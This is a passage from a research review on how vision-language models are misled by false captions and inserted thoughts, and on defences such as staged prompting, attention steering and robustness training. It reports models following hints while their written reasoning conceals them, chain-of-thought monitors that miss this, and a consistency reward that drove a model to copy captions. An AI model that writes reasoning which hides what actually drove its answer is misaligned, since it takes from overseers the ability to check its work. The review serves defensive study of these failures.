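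QVQ-72B lost 0.89, Mulberry-Qwen2-VL-7B lost 0.71 and Kimi-VL Thinking lost 0.53. Each of these reasoning models lost more than its paired chat model. Fang and colleagues also see a trend towards larger losses in larger reasoning models, but three models from different developers are too few to establish one.

Their proposed explanation is that reasoning models search depth-first, committing to one interpretation of the image and elaborating on it, while chat models search breadth-first, considering several interpretations before choosing. The group illustrates this with example responses and tests two predictions, but doesn't count how many interpretations each kind of model considers.

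One prediction is that reasoning models are overconfident. Fang and colleagues measured the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and found 0.188 for the chat model Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 0.325 for the reasoning model QVQ-72B. QVQ came out a month before Qwen2.5-VL, so it can't be a version of that model with added reasoning training, although the group treats the two as counterparts. Part of the difference may come from improvements between model generations.

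The other prediction is that making a chat model reason step by step lowers its accuracy. Accuracy fell by 2.8 to 8.3 points in the five chat models tested this way. This is stronger evidence, since only the prompt changed. It still doesn't show whether the models considered fewer interpretations, and a chat model that reasons on request may do so less well than a model trained to reason.

Other studies partly support this. After an image swap, the Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL lost more accuracy than the Instruct versions. On RefCOCOg, none of the four reasoning models made from Qwen2.5-VL-7B resisted false captions clearly better than the original, and three did worse. But experiments by Lai and Huang show that step-by-step reasoning doesn't always increase the effect of false text.

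### Judging the image before reading the text

*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tests whether a model resists false text better if it describes the image before it sees the text. The test used 499 computer-generated pictures of unusual scenes and 499 ordinary photographs. For each image, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question, the correct answer, and true, false and irrelevant sentences. One picture shows someone adding salt to coffee. When GPT-5.1 received this picture together with a false sentence that mentions sugar, it answered "sugar".

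Their staged method has two steps:

1. A "witness" sees the image and the question but not the added sentence. It describes what is visible and states its confidence from 0 to 1.
2. An "arbiter" sees the question, the sentence and the witness's report, but not the image. It has instructions to trust the report over the sentence if confidence is above 0.7, and to rely on the sentence only if confidence is below 0.4 or the witness couldn't see the relevant detail.

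The same model plays both roles. With this method, GPT-5.1 correctly answered "salt". The next table shows accuracy on the unusual pictures. Every column except the first involves the false sentence or the staged method. The "report alone" column scores the witness's description as the final answer.

| Model | Image only | Image and false text together | Witness's report alone | Staged, witness sees false text | Staged, witness doesn't see it |
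|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 49.7% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 66.7% | 54.9% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 35.9% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 39.7% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 32.5% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 48.3% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

The staged method beat the ordinary combined prompt for every model except Qwen3-VL Instruct, but hiding the text from the witness accounts for less than half of that gain. Hiding it raised accuracy by 20.5 points for GPT-5.1 and by 3.5 to 8.2 points for four other models, but lowered it by 5.2 points for Kimi. Even these differences may overstate the effect of hiding the text, because the prompt for the witness that saw the text encouraged it to use that text to identify objects.

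A bigger problem is that many of the questions ask what is usual, such as "What utensil is typically used to eat soup from a bowl?" The picture for that question shows a fork, so the scoring counts "spoon" as wrong, although it is the natural answer. This could explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 8.6% with no added text.

It could also explain why false text *raised* accuracy for five of the six models. The combined prompt told the model to prioritise the image if it conflicted with the text, which hints that the question is about this particular picture. A true sentence creates no such conflict, and the same five models did worse with true sentences than with false ones. Gemini, for example, scored 44.1% with true text and 66.7% with false text. The arbiter is told more explicitly to answer from this image and not from what is typical, so much of the staged method's advantage may come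 from making the question clearer.

GPT-5.1 is the exception, since false text clearly misled it. With the combined prompt, it repeated the false claim in 92% of cases. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs also fell from 64.0% without text to 39.1% with false text. But a single call was enough for most of the improvement. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5% on the unusual pictures when one prompt asked it to list the evidence in the image and the claims in the text separately before answering.

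The effect of step-by-step reasoning also varied. A prompt that warned about misleading text and asked the model to reason step by step raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 7.9% to 48.1% and Claude's from 52.3% to 65.1%, but lowered Gemini's from 66.7% to 46.2%. Qwen3-VL Instruct did much better than the Thinking version when given the image and text together, as Fang and colleagues would predict, but the Thinking version did better with the staged method.

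Lai and Huang found that the wording of the false text made a large difference as well. With a shorter, less detailed version of the false sentence, GPT-5.1 scored 48.3% instead of 7.9%. They also had GPT-4o rewrite the false text for 100 of the unusual pictures:

| Model | Image and GPT-4o's false text together | Staged method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% |
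| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 84% | 68% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88% | 72% |

With this text, the staged method helped only GPT-5.1 and lowered accuracy for the other three models. Lai and Huang therefore recommend testing a model on a small sample of the text it will encounter before choosing between the two methods.

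## What the written reasoning and the model's internals show

A model that answers correctly despite a false statement may have pointed out that the statement conflicts with the image, or it may have agreed with the statement in its thinking block. The final answer alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so researchers have compared models' reasoning with their answers and measured probabilities and attention inside the models.

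### Matching the answer to the reasoning

Zhao and colleagues gave a language model, Qwen3-32B, each question, thinking block and answer, and had it check whether the answer matched the conclusion of the thinking. Qwen3-32B ignored whether the answer was correct. Only the final conclusion counted, so a response could be consistent even if the thinking had changed direction earlier. In one response, the thinking concluded that a picture showed one curtain, but the model chose the option for two. Two was correct, so the response was right but inconsistent.

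Human annotators mostly agreed with the automatic judge. Eight annotators labelled 600 responses from SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial, with three assigned to each response. All three chose the same label in 92.3% of cases, and the judge matched the majority in 91.8%. The judge labelled 208 responses inconsistent, but the majority considered 41 of those consistent. It labelled only 8 responses consistent that the majority considered inconsistent. The study's inconsistency rates are therefore probably somewhat too high, though the annotators still found 29% of these responses inconsistent.

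Zhao and colleagues call a model's reasoning faithful when its stated conclusion matches the final answer, but they say that this doesn't show whether the reasoning produced the answer. A mismatch is evidence that the model didn't simply take its answer from that conclusion, while a match is weaker evidence that it did, because a model can settle on an answer first and then write reasoning that supports it.

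Some models seem to settle on an answer very early. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, cut off the reasoning of 18 VLMs after each step and recorded which option the model favored at that point. With no limit on reasoning length, Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct had typically settled on its final answer before writing any steps (a median of 0 steps for correct answers). The Thinking version took a median of 6 steps when it was right, but only 1 when it was wrong.

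The group also compared answers before and after reasoning on 436 geometry problems from MathVerse. The Instruct version answered 272 correctly before reasoning and 338 after, while the Thinking version went from 127 to 307. The Thinking version's answers depended much more on its reasoning, although it may have started low partly because it is bad at answering without the reasoning it was trained to write. Zhao and colleagues found almost no average benefit from reasoning, but most of their questions were about counting and spatial relations, which need fewer steps than geometry.

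### Robust models with inconsistent reasoning

Of the open reasoning models Zhao and colleagues tested, the ones that best withstood false reasoning also gave answers that were the least consistent with their own thinking. Many of their right answers came after thinking that had reached the wrong conclusion. These models were the least consistent even when nothing was inserted.

Part of this pattern follows from how the two measures work. In a hypothetical example, two models still accept the false statement at the end of their thinking in 80% of responses, and are right and consistent in the other 20%. The first always answers from its thinking, so it is right 20% of the time and always consistent. The second gives an answer that contradicts its thinking in half of the 80%, and is right whenever it does so. It is right 60% of the time but consistent only 60% of the time. The second model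 is more robust, though its thinking is no better. A model can improve on both measures only by rejecting the false statement while it is still thinking.

The closed models were both more robust and more consistent than the open ones, so the two qualities can go together. But their consistency is harder to interpret, because a model that has already chosen its answer in hidden reasoning can easily write visible reasoning to match.

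It's debatable whether ignoring a false opening sentence is a fault. Someone who wants to know how many chairs are in a picture is better off with a model that ignores it. Also, the experimenters wrote the sentence, so if the model adds little to it, the mismatch is between the model's answer and the experimenters' words.

But a model can ignore the sentence without comment, describe the picture correctly and still pass the consistency test. It fails when its reasoning ends with one conclusion and its answer gives another. This mismatch is a problem for anyone who reads the reasoning to check the answer, such as a doctor who gets a correct diagnosis with an explanation that supports a different one.

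When the models answered wrongly despite a correct opening thought, their answers often contradicted their reasoning. This makes the inconsistency look worse, because disregarding only false reasoning would be an advantage, but these models sometimes disregarded correct reasoning too.

False captions led to fewer inconsistent responses than false thoughts did, but roughly 10 to 15% of all responses still paired a right answer with mismatched reasoning. In most responses with right answers, the reasoning described the picture without mentioning the caption. For example, one caption falsely placed an orange cat lower than a white boat. VLAA-Thinker wrote that the cat was on a bench above the ground and the boat was on the water, and correctly chose the boat. This reasoning supports the answer, but a user reading it wouldn't learn that the caption was wrong.

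A model's reasoning and answer could agree even if neither depended on the image. The models were noticeably more consistent on MMBench, which covers perception and common sense, than on the spatial benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models can answer many MMBench questions from general knowledge or cues in the text.

### Recovering without mentioning the error

Lyu and colleagues examined how models recover from a false sentence at the start of their thinking. They sampled 3,000 responses to questions in the capable set, 100 from each of the ten models on each of the three tasks. Claude and Gemini labelled the responses independently and agreed on 89.5% of the labels. The table shows Claude's labels. The last column applies Zhao and colleagues' definition, which Lyu and colleagues didn't test.

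| What the model did | Responses | Final answer correct | Would reasoning and answer match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated that the inserted sentence contradicts the image | 431 | 95% | Usually |
| Used the true fact without mentioning the inserted sentence | 1,250 | 97% | Usually |
| Built on the false sentence in its thinking but not in its answer | 330 | 87% | No |
| Built on the false sentence throughout | 800 | 2% | Usually |
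| Unclear, missing or cut-off reasoning | 189 | 39% | Unclear |

In more than half of the recoveries, the model used the true fact without acknowledging the false one. These silent recoveries made up 60.7% of the correct responses when Claude labeled them and 54.7% when Gemini did. Even Gemma-4-26B, the most robust of the ten models, openly corrected the false sentence in less than a third of its recoveries.

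Claude and Gemini agreed less about whether a response had noted the conflict. Among the 740 responses that gave the implied wrong answer, Claude labeled 18 as noting it and Gemini labeled 54. By either count, these responses rarely expressed doubt about the false sentence.

A model that recovers without writing a correction may still have checked the image. It may have compared the misleading sentence with the image without saying so, or it may have read the image as usual and never used the sentence. The written reasoning looks the same in both cases. Counting only explicit corrections would greatly underestimate how often models recover.

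The group then searched all 24,451 responses to capable-set questions for an explicit answer inside the thinking block. In 2,914 of them, the model committed to the false answer while thinking, and in 742 of those (25.5%) it still ended with the right one. A model committed to the right answer while thinking and then gave the implied wrong one in only 22 responses.

These counts are probably too low, because only 34% of the thinking blocks stated an answer explicitly. Gemini also checked the labelled sample for implied conclusions, and the rate of recovery after a false conclusion was similar, at 22.7%.

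The rate varied greatly between models:

| Model | Thinking committed to the false answer | Final answer still correct |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B | 651 | 290 (44.5%) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 627 | 179 (28.5%) |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 506 | 16 (3.2%) |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 334 | 86 (25.7%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 240 | 66 (27.5%) |
| Kimi-VL | 166 | 17 (10.2%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 162 | 19 (11.7%) |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 106 | 42 (39.6%) |
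| Qwen3.5-35B | 103 | 18 (17.5%) |
| Gemma-4-26B | 19 | 9 (47.4%) |

MiMo and InternVL account for almost two thirds of the 742 cases. ERNIE committed to the false answer nearly as often as they did but almost never recovered. Gemma rarely committed to the false answer, so its robustness comes mainly from better reasoning rather than from overriding bad reasoning at the end.

When a model overrode its thinking, the text after the thinking block typically restarted the task and answered from the image. Phan and colleagues considered whether text-only models that answered correctly after faulty arithmetic had also redone the task, and argued against it. But this explanation fits the image tasks well, because the model can still use the picture after it finishes thinking.

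### Why fluent reasoning can hide the influence of text

A reader who knows that the input contains a false statement can look for its effect on the reasoning, but in ordinary use the reader may not know. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tested how much harder it is to detect the influence of misleading text without that knowledge.

Researchers used MathVerse problems in which the entire question appeared inside the image, and added a hint to the prompt that pointed to a wrong option. Since the hint was the only text about the problem, a model that followed it was relying on text over the image. The hints included a professor's supposed answer, the user's own guess, a debugging message and a claim that the model had bribed someone for the solution. The researchers kept only problems that a model answered correctly in more than half of ten attempts without a hint. Most hints made the models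 choose the suggested option more often. The professor's answer had more effect than the user's guess, and the debugging message had little effect.

A second model, Qwen3-VL-32B Instruct, then monitored the reasoning in two ways. As a hint monitor, it was told that there might be a hint and judged whether the hint had influenced the reasoning. As an image monitor, it was not told about hints and judged whether the reasoning model had relied mainly on the image or on text. Each monitor's score is the rate at which it detects real influence multiplied by the rate at which it correctly reports none. A perfect monitor scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.25 (0.5 times 0.5).

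The two reasoning models, Qwen3-VL-Thinking (8 and 32 billion parameters), mentioned the hints more openly than the two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-VL (7 and 32 billion). The hint monitor therefore did better on the reasoning models. The image monitor did better on the instruction-tuned models, because their short reasoning made contradictions easy to see.

In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated an angle of 55°, noted that this wasn't among the options, and chose the hinted 90° without mentioning the hint. The hint monitor reported that the model had ignored the hint, but the image monitor detected that the reasoning didn't support the answer.

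The reasoning models' longer text often worked the hint into a coherent argument, which an image monitor that isn't given the hint can misclassify as based on the picture. In one example, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking correctly calculated a length, then noted that the professor had given a different answer and wrote "So clearly, I made a mistake here." It confirmed its own result with a second method but still chose the professor's answer. Most of this reasoning comes from the diagram, so a monitor prompted to identify what the model *mainly* relied on could easily pick the image, even though the professor's hint decided the answer.

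This response would also pass the consistency test, because its thinking ends by accepting the professor's answer, while the response with the 55° angle would fail. The reasoning model would therefore look better on consistency alone, even though both models followed the hint.

Using a different monitor didn't solve the problem. InternVL3-38B detected hints about as well as the original image monitor but was worse at judging reliance on the image. GPT-5.4-mini scored about the same as the original in a smaller test with one hint and two models.

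The comparison between the instruction-tuned and reasoning models is weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning training. The instruction-tuned models belong to an older Qwen generation, so other differences could affect how openly they mention a hint. Running the test on the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL would better separate the effect of reasoning training from those differences.

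### Uncertainty and the probability of the correct option

A model's probabilities can reveal changes that don't alter its answer. Zhao and colleagues looked at the token for the answer letter and considered only the valid options. If $p(o)$ is the probability of option $o$ and the probabilities add up to 1, the letter entropy is

$$H = -\sum_o p(o)\log p(o)$$

Entropy is 0 when a model puts all its probability on one option and highest when the model spreads its probability equally (1.39 for four options with natural logarithms). It doesn't depend on which option is correct, so a model that gives one option 97% and the other three 1% each has an entropy of 0.17 whether the 97% is on the correct option or a wrong one. The group therefore also recorded the probability of the correct option, which is 0.97 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

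False thoughts and false captions lowered the probability of the correct option in all five open models. Under false thoughts, the correct option lost nearly all of its probability in VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, but entropy changed only moderately, so these two models had become confident in a wrong option. The correct option kept more of its probability in ViGoRL-Spatial and SpaceR.

Disclaimers, which also raise accuracy, restored much of the lost probability, often bringing it close to normal. Entropy stayed above its normal level, so the models' predictions remained less certain. Zhao and colleagues conclude that misleading text hadn't completely erased the models' knowledge. The result doesn't show that a model was representing the right answer while it followed the false text, because the image is still in the context and the model can process it again after the disclaimer.

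The group also tested whether a model's normal probabilities could predict which questions it would still answer correctly under misleading text. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) for two predictors: the normal probability of the correct option (P) and low normal entropy (E).

| Model | Stop-Think: P | Stop-Think: E | False thought: P | False thought: E | False caption: P | False caption: E |
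|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceR | 0.958 | 0.732 | 0.945 | 0.778 | 0.722 | 0.638 |
| Video-R1 | 0.881 | 0.740 | 0.883 | 0.814 | 0.732 | 0.710 |
| ViGoRL-Spatial | 0.899 | 0.727 | 0.805 | 0.751 | 0.670 | 0.590 |
| Vision-R1 | 0.818 | 0.565 | 0.637 | 0.657 | 0.653 | 0.487 |
| VLAA-Thinker | 0.731 | 0.653 | 0.611 | 0.605 | 0.635 | 0.594 |

The probability of the correct option was the better predictor in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and it worked especially well for SpaceR under false thoughts. Zhao and colleagues describe models like SpaceR as "stubborn experts", which keep their own answer when they are confident in it, even if their reasoning leads to a different one. This description fits SpaceR's inconsistent reasoning.

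The paper describes Vision-R1's confidence as brittle and cites its score of 0.565 under Stop-Think. But that is the entropy score, and the model's probability score in the same test is 0.818. Its score of 0.637 under false thoughts supports the description better.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that users of the more robust models could filter out errors by setting a confidence threshold. The table gives limited support for this, because nobody can calculate the probability of the *correct* option without knowing the answer. Entropy can be calculated without the answer, but its scores for false captions range from 0.49 to 0.71, which is too low for a reliable filter. The high scores for probability may also partly reflect questions that a model gets wrong even without misleading text.

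### What the hidden states contain

Between input and output, a model represents each token as a series of vectors called hidden states. Lyu and colleagues studied these in InternVL3.5-8B and MiMo-VL-7B, using 250 questions about photographs. They trained a simple classifier, known as a linear probe, on the hidden state at the end of the inserted sentence. The probe distinguished true sentences from false ones with 74% to 83% accuracy, depending on the model and layer.

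This might mean that the models detect the conflict internally, but most of the false sentences used the word "blue", so a probe could get some of its accuracy from the wording alone. A second probe used the hidden state after a false sentence to predict which of ten possible answers was correct. It was right 33% to 34% of the time for InternVL and 40% to 42% for MiMo, while guessing from the false answer alone would be right 28.8% of the time. The group considers InternVL's result no better than this baseline. MiMo's result is clearly above the baseline overall, but by only about 5 points on the questions where the model went on to adopt the false answer. So there is little sign that misled models have the right answer available at this position.

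The group also used the logit lens, which treats an intermediate layer as if it were the last one and reads off the words it favors. In 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, the balance between the right and wrong answers at the end of the false sentence didn't predict whether the model would recover. A difference appeared over the next 32 tokens. In InternVL, every layer favored the right answer in responses that recovered and the wrong answer in those that didn't. In MiMo, the two kinds of response differed only in the last few layers.

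So whether a response recovers doesn't seem to be decided by the time the false sentence ends. But the later difference doesn't explain why some responses recover, because a response may already contain the answer within those 32 tokens, and the lens may only be detecting the words the model is about to write.

### Do misled models stop attending to the image?

When a model generates a token, each layer uses attention weights to determine how much information to take from each earlier token. The models may fail because they give too little weight to the image once they have text to follow. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) supports a version of this explanation. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary, multimodal reasoning models attend less to the image and hallucinate more as their reasoning gets longer.

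Lyu and colleagues tested whether models adopt a false opening sentence because they pay less attention to the image. They fed recorded responses back through four models and measured the share of attention that went to the image in four middle layers, for up to 100 tokens after the false sentence. Each cell below shows this share first for responses that recovered, then for those that adopted the false answer. Bold marks differences that are unlikely to be due to chance.

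| Model | Photographs | Charts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | **6.6% / 4.9%** | 11.5% / 11.7% | 15.3% / 14.4% |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 8.1% / 8.6% | 11.4% / 11.9% | 11.5% / 11.2% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 6.6% / 6.9% | 11.7% / 11.6% | **13.4% / 10.3%** |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | **5.5% / 4.1%** | 9.0% / 7.9% | 11.3% / 10.8% |

In nine of the twelve cells, attention to the image did not clearly differ between responses that recovered and those that didn't. In the other three, it was 30% to 36% higher in responses that recovered. Misled models therefore still attended to the image, although some attended to it less.

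They might still have attended to the wrong part of the picture. For 159 photograph questions, the group had boxes marking the object in question, and compared the density of attention inside the box with that in the rest of the image:

| Model | Recovered | Adopted the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 3.1 times | 1.5 times |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 3.8 times | 3.9 times |

MiMo is a clear counterexample to the lost-attention explanation, since it attended to the right object just as strongly when it was misled. InternVL attended to the object only half as strongly when misled, so lower attention could be part of the problem. But the lower attention could also be a result of being misled, because a model that immediately repeats the false answer needs to attend to the object less than one that describes it.

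The check cue, which raised recovery on photographs, didn't produce a lasting change in attention. In a related test that presented the false sentence as a condition of the problem, attention to the image rose after the cue but returned to its usual level within about 30 tokens, whether or not the model corrected its answer. Directly increasing attention to the image had little effect on recovery.

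These results are compatible with *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, because Lyu and colleagues measured only about the first 100 tokens. A model could adopt a false sentence early while attending normally to the image, then pay less attention to the image over thousands of tokens of reasoning. The early measurements can't show whether this later decline makes recovery harder.

Attention weights also don't show what a model does with the information it takes in. A model may attend to the black shorts in an image and still reason from a sentence that calls them blue.

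### Keeping track of where a fact came from

Another possibility is that models take in both the image and the false text but confuse which fact came from which. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (Hua, Yun and Pavlick, 2026) tested this on 11 open VLMs by pairing photographs with captions that described completely different scenes, then asking what was in the image or what was in the caption. The paper's measure, selectivity, is the share of valid answers that came from the requested source minus the share from the other. It is 1 for a model that always uses the requested source, 0 for one that uses both equally, and −1 for one that always uses the wrong source.

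Ten of the 11 models scored above zero, and InstructBLIP-7B scored below zero. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B were almost perfect, while many smaller models often reported the wrong source. Models that place special marker tokens around the image generally did better than those that don't, but they are also newer.

Hua and colleagues tested how much the image and caption markers matter by removing or swapping them in three of the best models. Selectivity fell but stayed above zero, even after a swap. If the models had relied only on the markers, swapping them should have reversed the answers. The models could still report the image content accurately, but their accuracy in reporting the caption fell to about chance.

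The likely reason is that image tokens are easy to recognise by their content. Even before the language model processes them, their vectors differ so much from those of text that a linear probe can separate the two perfectly, whereas a caption without its label is just more text in the prompt. The wording of the question also matters. Qwen2.5-VL-32B could find the caption without a label when Hua and colleagues called it a "text", but it depended heavily on the label when they called it a "document".

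The markers also change how a model represents the tokens that follow them. The group ran a model with the markers, saved the hidden states of the image and caption tokens, and inserted them into a second run without the markers. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, selectivity for captions recovered from near zero to about 0.6, so the tokens' hidden states had kept some information about their source.

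The group also made the models confuse the sources by training small changes to the markers' hidden states and applying them in the early and middle layers. Qwen2.5-VL-32B then reported the wrong source almost every time.

The stronger models can distinguish image from caption when a question requires it, so confusing the two probably isn't the main reason they follow false captions. Most questions in the misleading-caption tests are only about the scene and don't specify a source. A model may be able to tell the two apart but not use that ability to decide which to rely on. Smaller models may confuse them.

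However, this evidence is fairly indirect. Telling a picture of a beach from a caption about an office is easier than remembering whether "blue" came from a picture of a pair of shorts or from a sentence about them. Hua and colleagues also didn't test statements in the thinking block. Those statements have no labels to show whether the model read them from the image, took them from the prompt or made them up, and unlabeled captions were the ones the models had trouble identifying.

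## Attempts to make models more robust

If misled models fail because they attend too little to the image, increasing that attention should help them recover. Lyu and colleagues tried this on InternVL3.5-8B and MiMo-VL-7B without retraining them. One method doubled the scores that determine how much attention the middle layers give to image tokens. Another, SAVAA, raised the scores by an amount that depended on the estimated risk at each step. The table shows recovery from a false statement at the start of the thinking, averaged over photographs, charts and mathematics.

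| | InternVL3.5-8B | MiMo-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 61.1% | 70.3% |
| Doubled image scores | 58.4% | 70.8% |
| SAVAA | 58.6% | 75.0% |

The changes range from −2.7 to +4.7 points, and only MiMo's gain with SAVAA is unlikely to be due to chance. A stronger version of SAVAA, which also lowers the scores of text tokens, hurt performance. When the false statement appeared as a condition of the problem, this version cut MiMo's recovery from 47.0% to 35.1% and raised the number of unfinished responses from 73 to 356 out of 750. A model probably can't ignore text in general, because it relies on the text of the question and its own earlier steps.

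These results fit the attention measurements, in which most misled models still attended to the image. But both methods strengthen attention to the whole image, so the results don't show whether attending more to the relevant object would help.

### Looking again and removing the false text

After their LogicGraph tests, Zhu and colleagues propose Active Visual-Context Refinement, which also works without training. When the model seems uncertain at an important point in its reasoning, the method interrupts it and retrieves specific video frames for it to check. If the model then corrects itself, the method replaces the trial and error with a short factual summary, so the false words are no longer in the context. Zhu and colleagues report that this raises accuracy and the rate at which models explicitly reject the false detail.

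Because the method combines a second look with the removal of text, the overall gain doesn't show which of the two matters more. The experiments by Fan and colleagues suggest that removal matters a lot, since their models corrected far more of their own mistakes when the wrong reasoning was gone. (Having a model describe the image before it reads the text, as Lai and Huang did, avoids the need to remove anything.)

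The method has two likely weak points. It acts only when the model shows signs of uncertainty, but false text often leaves a model confident in the wrong answer. And if the model misreads the frames again, the summary will keep the mistake and may delete details that could have exposed it.

### Reinforcement learning with true and false text

Another possible cause is that models get too little practice with unreliable text. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the reinforcement-learning method behind DeepSeek-R1. The model answered each question eight times. A response earned 0.1 for using the required format and 1 if the answer was also correct. GRPO then compares each response's reward $R_i$ with those of the other responses to the same question:

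$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_n)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_n)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all the responses to a question receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from it.

The group compared three sets of training data:

- **Spatial and counting questions:** 32,000 questions from SAT2 and 15,000 from PixMo-Count.
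- **With geometry:** the same questions plus 2,100 problems from Geometry3K.
- **With geometry and inserted text:** the same questions and problems, but each time a spatial or counting question came up, it had a 10% chance of including a false caption, and the same chance of a true caption, a false opening thought or a true opening thought. In the other 60% of cases, it stayed as it was.

Adding geometry raised normal accuracy on most of the five spatial benchmarks. Adding inserted text kept normal accuracy about the same and brought accuracy with false captions close to that level. False opening thoughts still did more harm than false captions. These results appear only in plots, without exact figures.

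The trained model often responded to a false caption by writing its own description of the image. In one example, the caption claimed that the books were closer to the shelves than the lamp was. The model began with a neutral remark about considering the spatial arrangement, described where each object was, and correctly chose the lamp. In other cases, the new description just paraphrased the false caption.

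Training included false captions and false thoughts equally often, so the amount of training can't explain why the thoughts did more harm. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models tend strongly to continue reasoning that has already begun but can treat a caption as optional. GRPO may add to the problem. If all eight responses follow the false thought, they earn nearly the same reward, and the model has no successful recovery to learn from.

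Training with unreliable text also didn't keep the models' reasoning consistent with their answers. Consistency generally fell during training on all three datasets, even on questions without inserted text. On questions with false captions, the model trained with inserted text gave more responses that were both correct and consistent than the other two, but the share of these responses still lagged behind its accuracy. This isn't surprising, because the reward depended only on the answer and the format.

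Zhao and colleagues found that changing the random seed, which determines the chance elements of a training run, sometimes mattered more than changing the data. Small differences between the three sets in any of these comparisons are therefore weak evidence that one set is better than another.

### Why rewarding consistency led to copying

Zhao and colleagues next tried to stop the loss of consistency by giving credit for a correct answer only if the reasoning supported it. They used Qwen3 to check whether the two matched. When the training data contained no inserted text, reasoning and answers stayed aligned, and the share of responses that were both correct and consistent generally rose on ordinary questions. But the model relied too much on misleading text.

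Combining the consistency reward with inserted text made training unstable, and the model often collapsed into copying. One question asked what lay between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates. The picture showed carrot sticks, but the caption said celery sticks. The model trained with inserted text alone described the items as orange and cylindrical and answered "carrot sticks". The model trained with both inserted text and the consistency reward repeated the caption's claim as its entire reasoning and answered "celery sticks".

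In another example, the question was whether one person was standing to the right of another, and the false opening thought was that they were. The model with both kinds of training answered "right" instead of yes or no.

According to Zhao and colleagues, copying a true caption always earns the full reward, since the answer is correct and the reasoning matches it. A model that describes the image itself can lose the reward if it makes a mistake or its reasoning doesn't match its answer. In a hypothetical case where such a model answers correctly 80% of the time and its reasoning supports 90% of those answers, it would earn the full reward 72% of the time.

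| | Copies the caption | Checks the image, only the answer counts | Checks the image, consistency also counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True caption | 100% | 80% | 72% |
| False caption | 0% | 80% | 72% |
| Average | 50% | 80% | 72% |

Requiring consistency makes copying more attractive. The advantage of copying on true captions grows from 20 to 28 points, and its disadvantage on average shrinks from 30 to 22 points.

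However, copying gets less reward than checking in this example, because true and false captions are equally common. Copying would be the better strategy only if checking succeeded less than half the time. The explanation therefore accounts for why training pushes the model towards copying, but not why the model ends up copying. Zhao and colleagues think their base model can't reliably tell valid text from invalid text, which would make checking less rewarding than it is in the table. They present the explanation as a hypothesis, and the seed problem makes it harder to test.

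### Training against misleading captions

In *Moground*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained seven open VLMs (2 to 8 billion parameters) with false captions but tested them with irrelevant ones. They define distraction as answering a question correctly from the image alone but wrongly once an irrelevant caption is added.

MoGround is a dataset of multiple-choice questions about photographs, charts, paintings and medical scans. Each question can be answered from only one source, either the image or the text. A language model tried every question with the image alone, the text alone and both together. Only questions with the right pattern of successes and failures were kept, which removed 74.5% of the candidates. Two people then checked 250 of the remaining questions and found that about 97% had the intended property.

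For training, the group took questions whose answers were in the image and either removed the caption or replaced it with a false one. The false caption changed only the relevant detail, so that it pointed to the wrong option most easily confused with the right one. Questions whose answers were in the text kept both text and image, so that the models didn't learn to ignore text altogether.

The group used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then added the resulting update $\Delta$ to the original weights $W_0$ at an adjustable strength $w$:

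$$W = W_0 + w\Delta$$

Distraction was lowest at strengths between 0.5 and 0.75 and rose above 0.75. General accuracy also declined at higher strengths, by as much as 10.3 points in one model at 1.5. The group chose 0.5 and compared the result with methods that don't change the model's weights. The table shows average distraction rates for the seven models.

| Method | MoGround test questions | Captions written to tempt the model | Questions from other datasets | Change in general accuracy |
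|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 27.4% | 2.6% | – |
| Instruction to judge from the image | 8.3% | 29.9% | 2.9% | +0.3 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.0% | 31.8% | 4.7% | −1.5 points |
| Contrastive decoding | 5.3% | 22.9% | 2.6% | +0.3 points |
| LoRA training | 3.7% | 13.6% | 1.9% | −0.1 points |

Contrastive decoding runs the model with and without the image and favors answers that the image makes more likely. It was the only method that helped without training, and it helped on only two of the three sets. Training reduced distraction on all three sets in every model, by an average of 51%, 47% and 29%. On the tempting captions, which a person wrote for 125 questions, the distraction rate fell by 67% of its original value for LLaVA-OneVision but by only 4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

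For comparison, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 had distraction rates of 9.1% and 11.7% on the tempting captions without this training.

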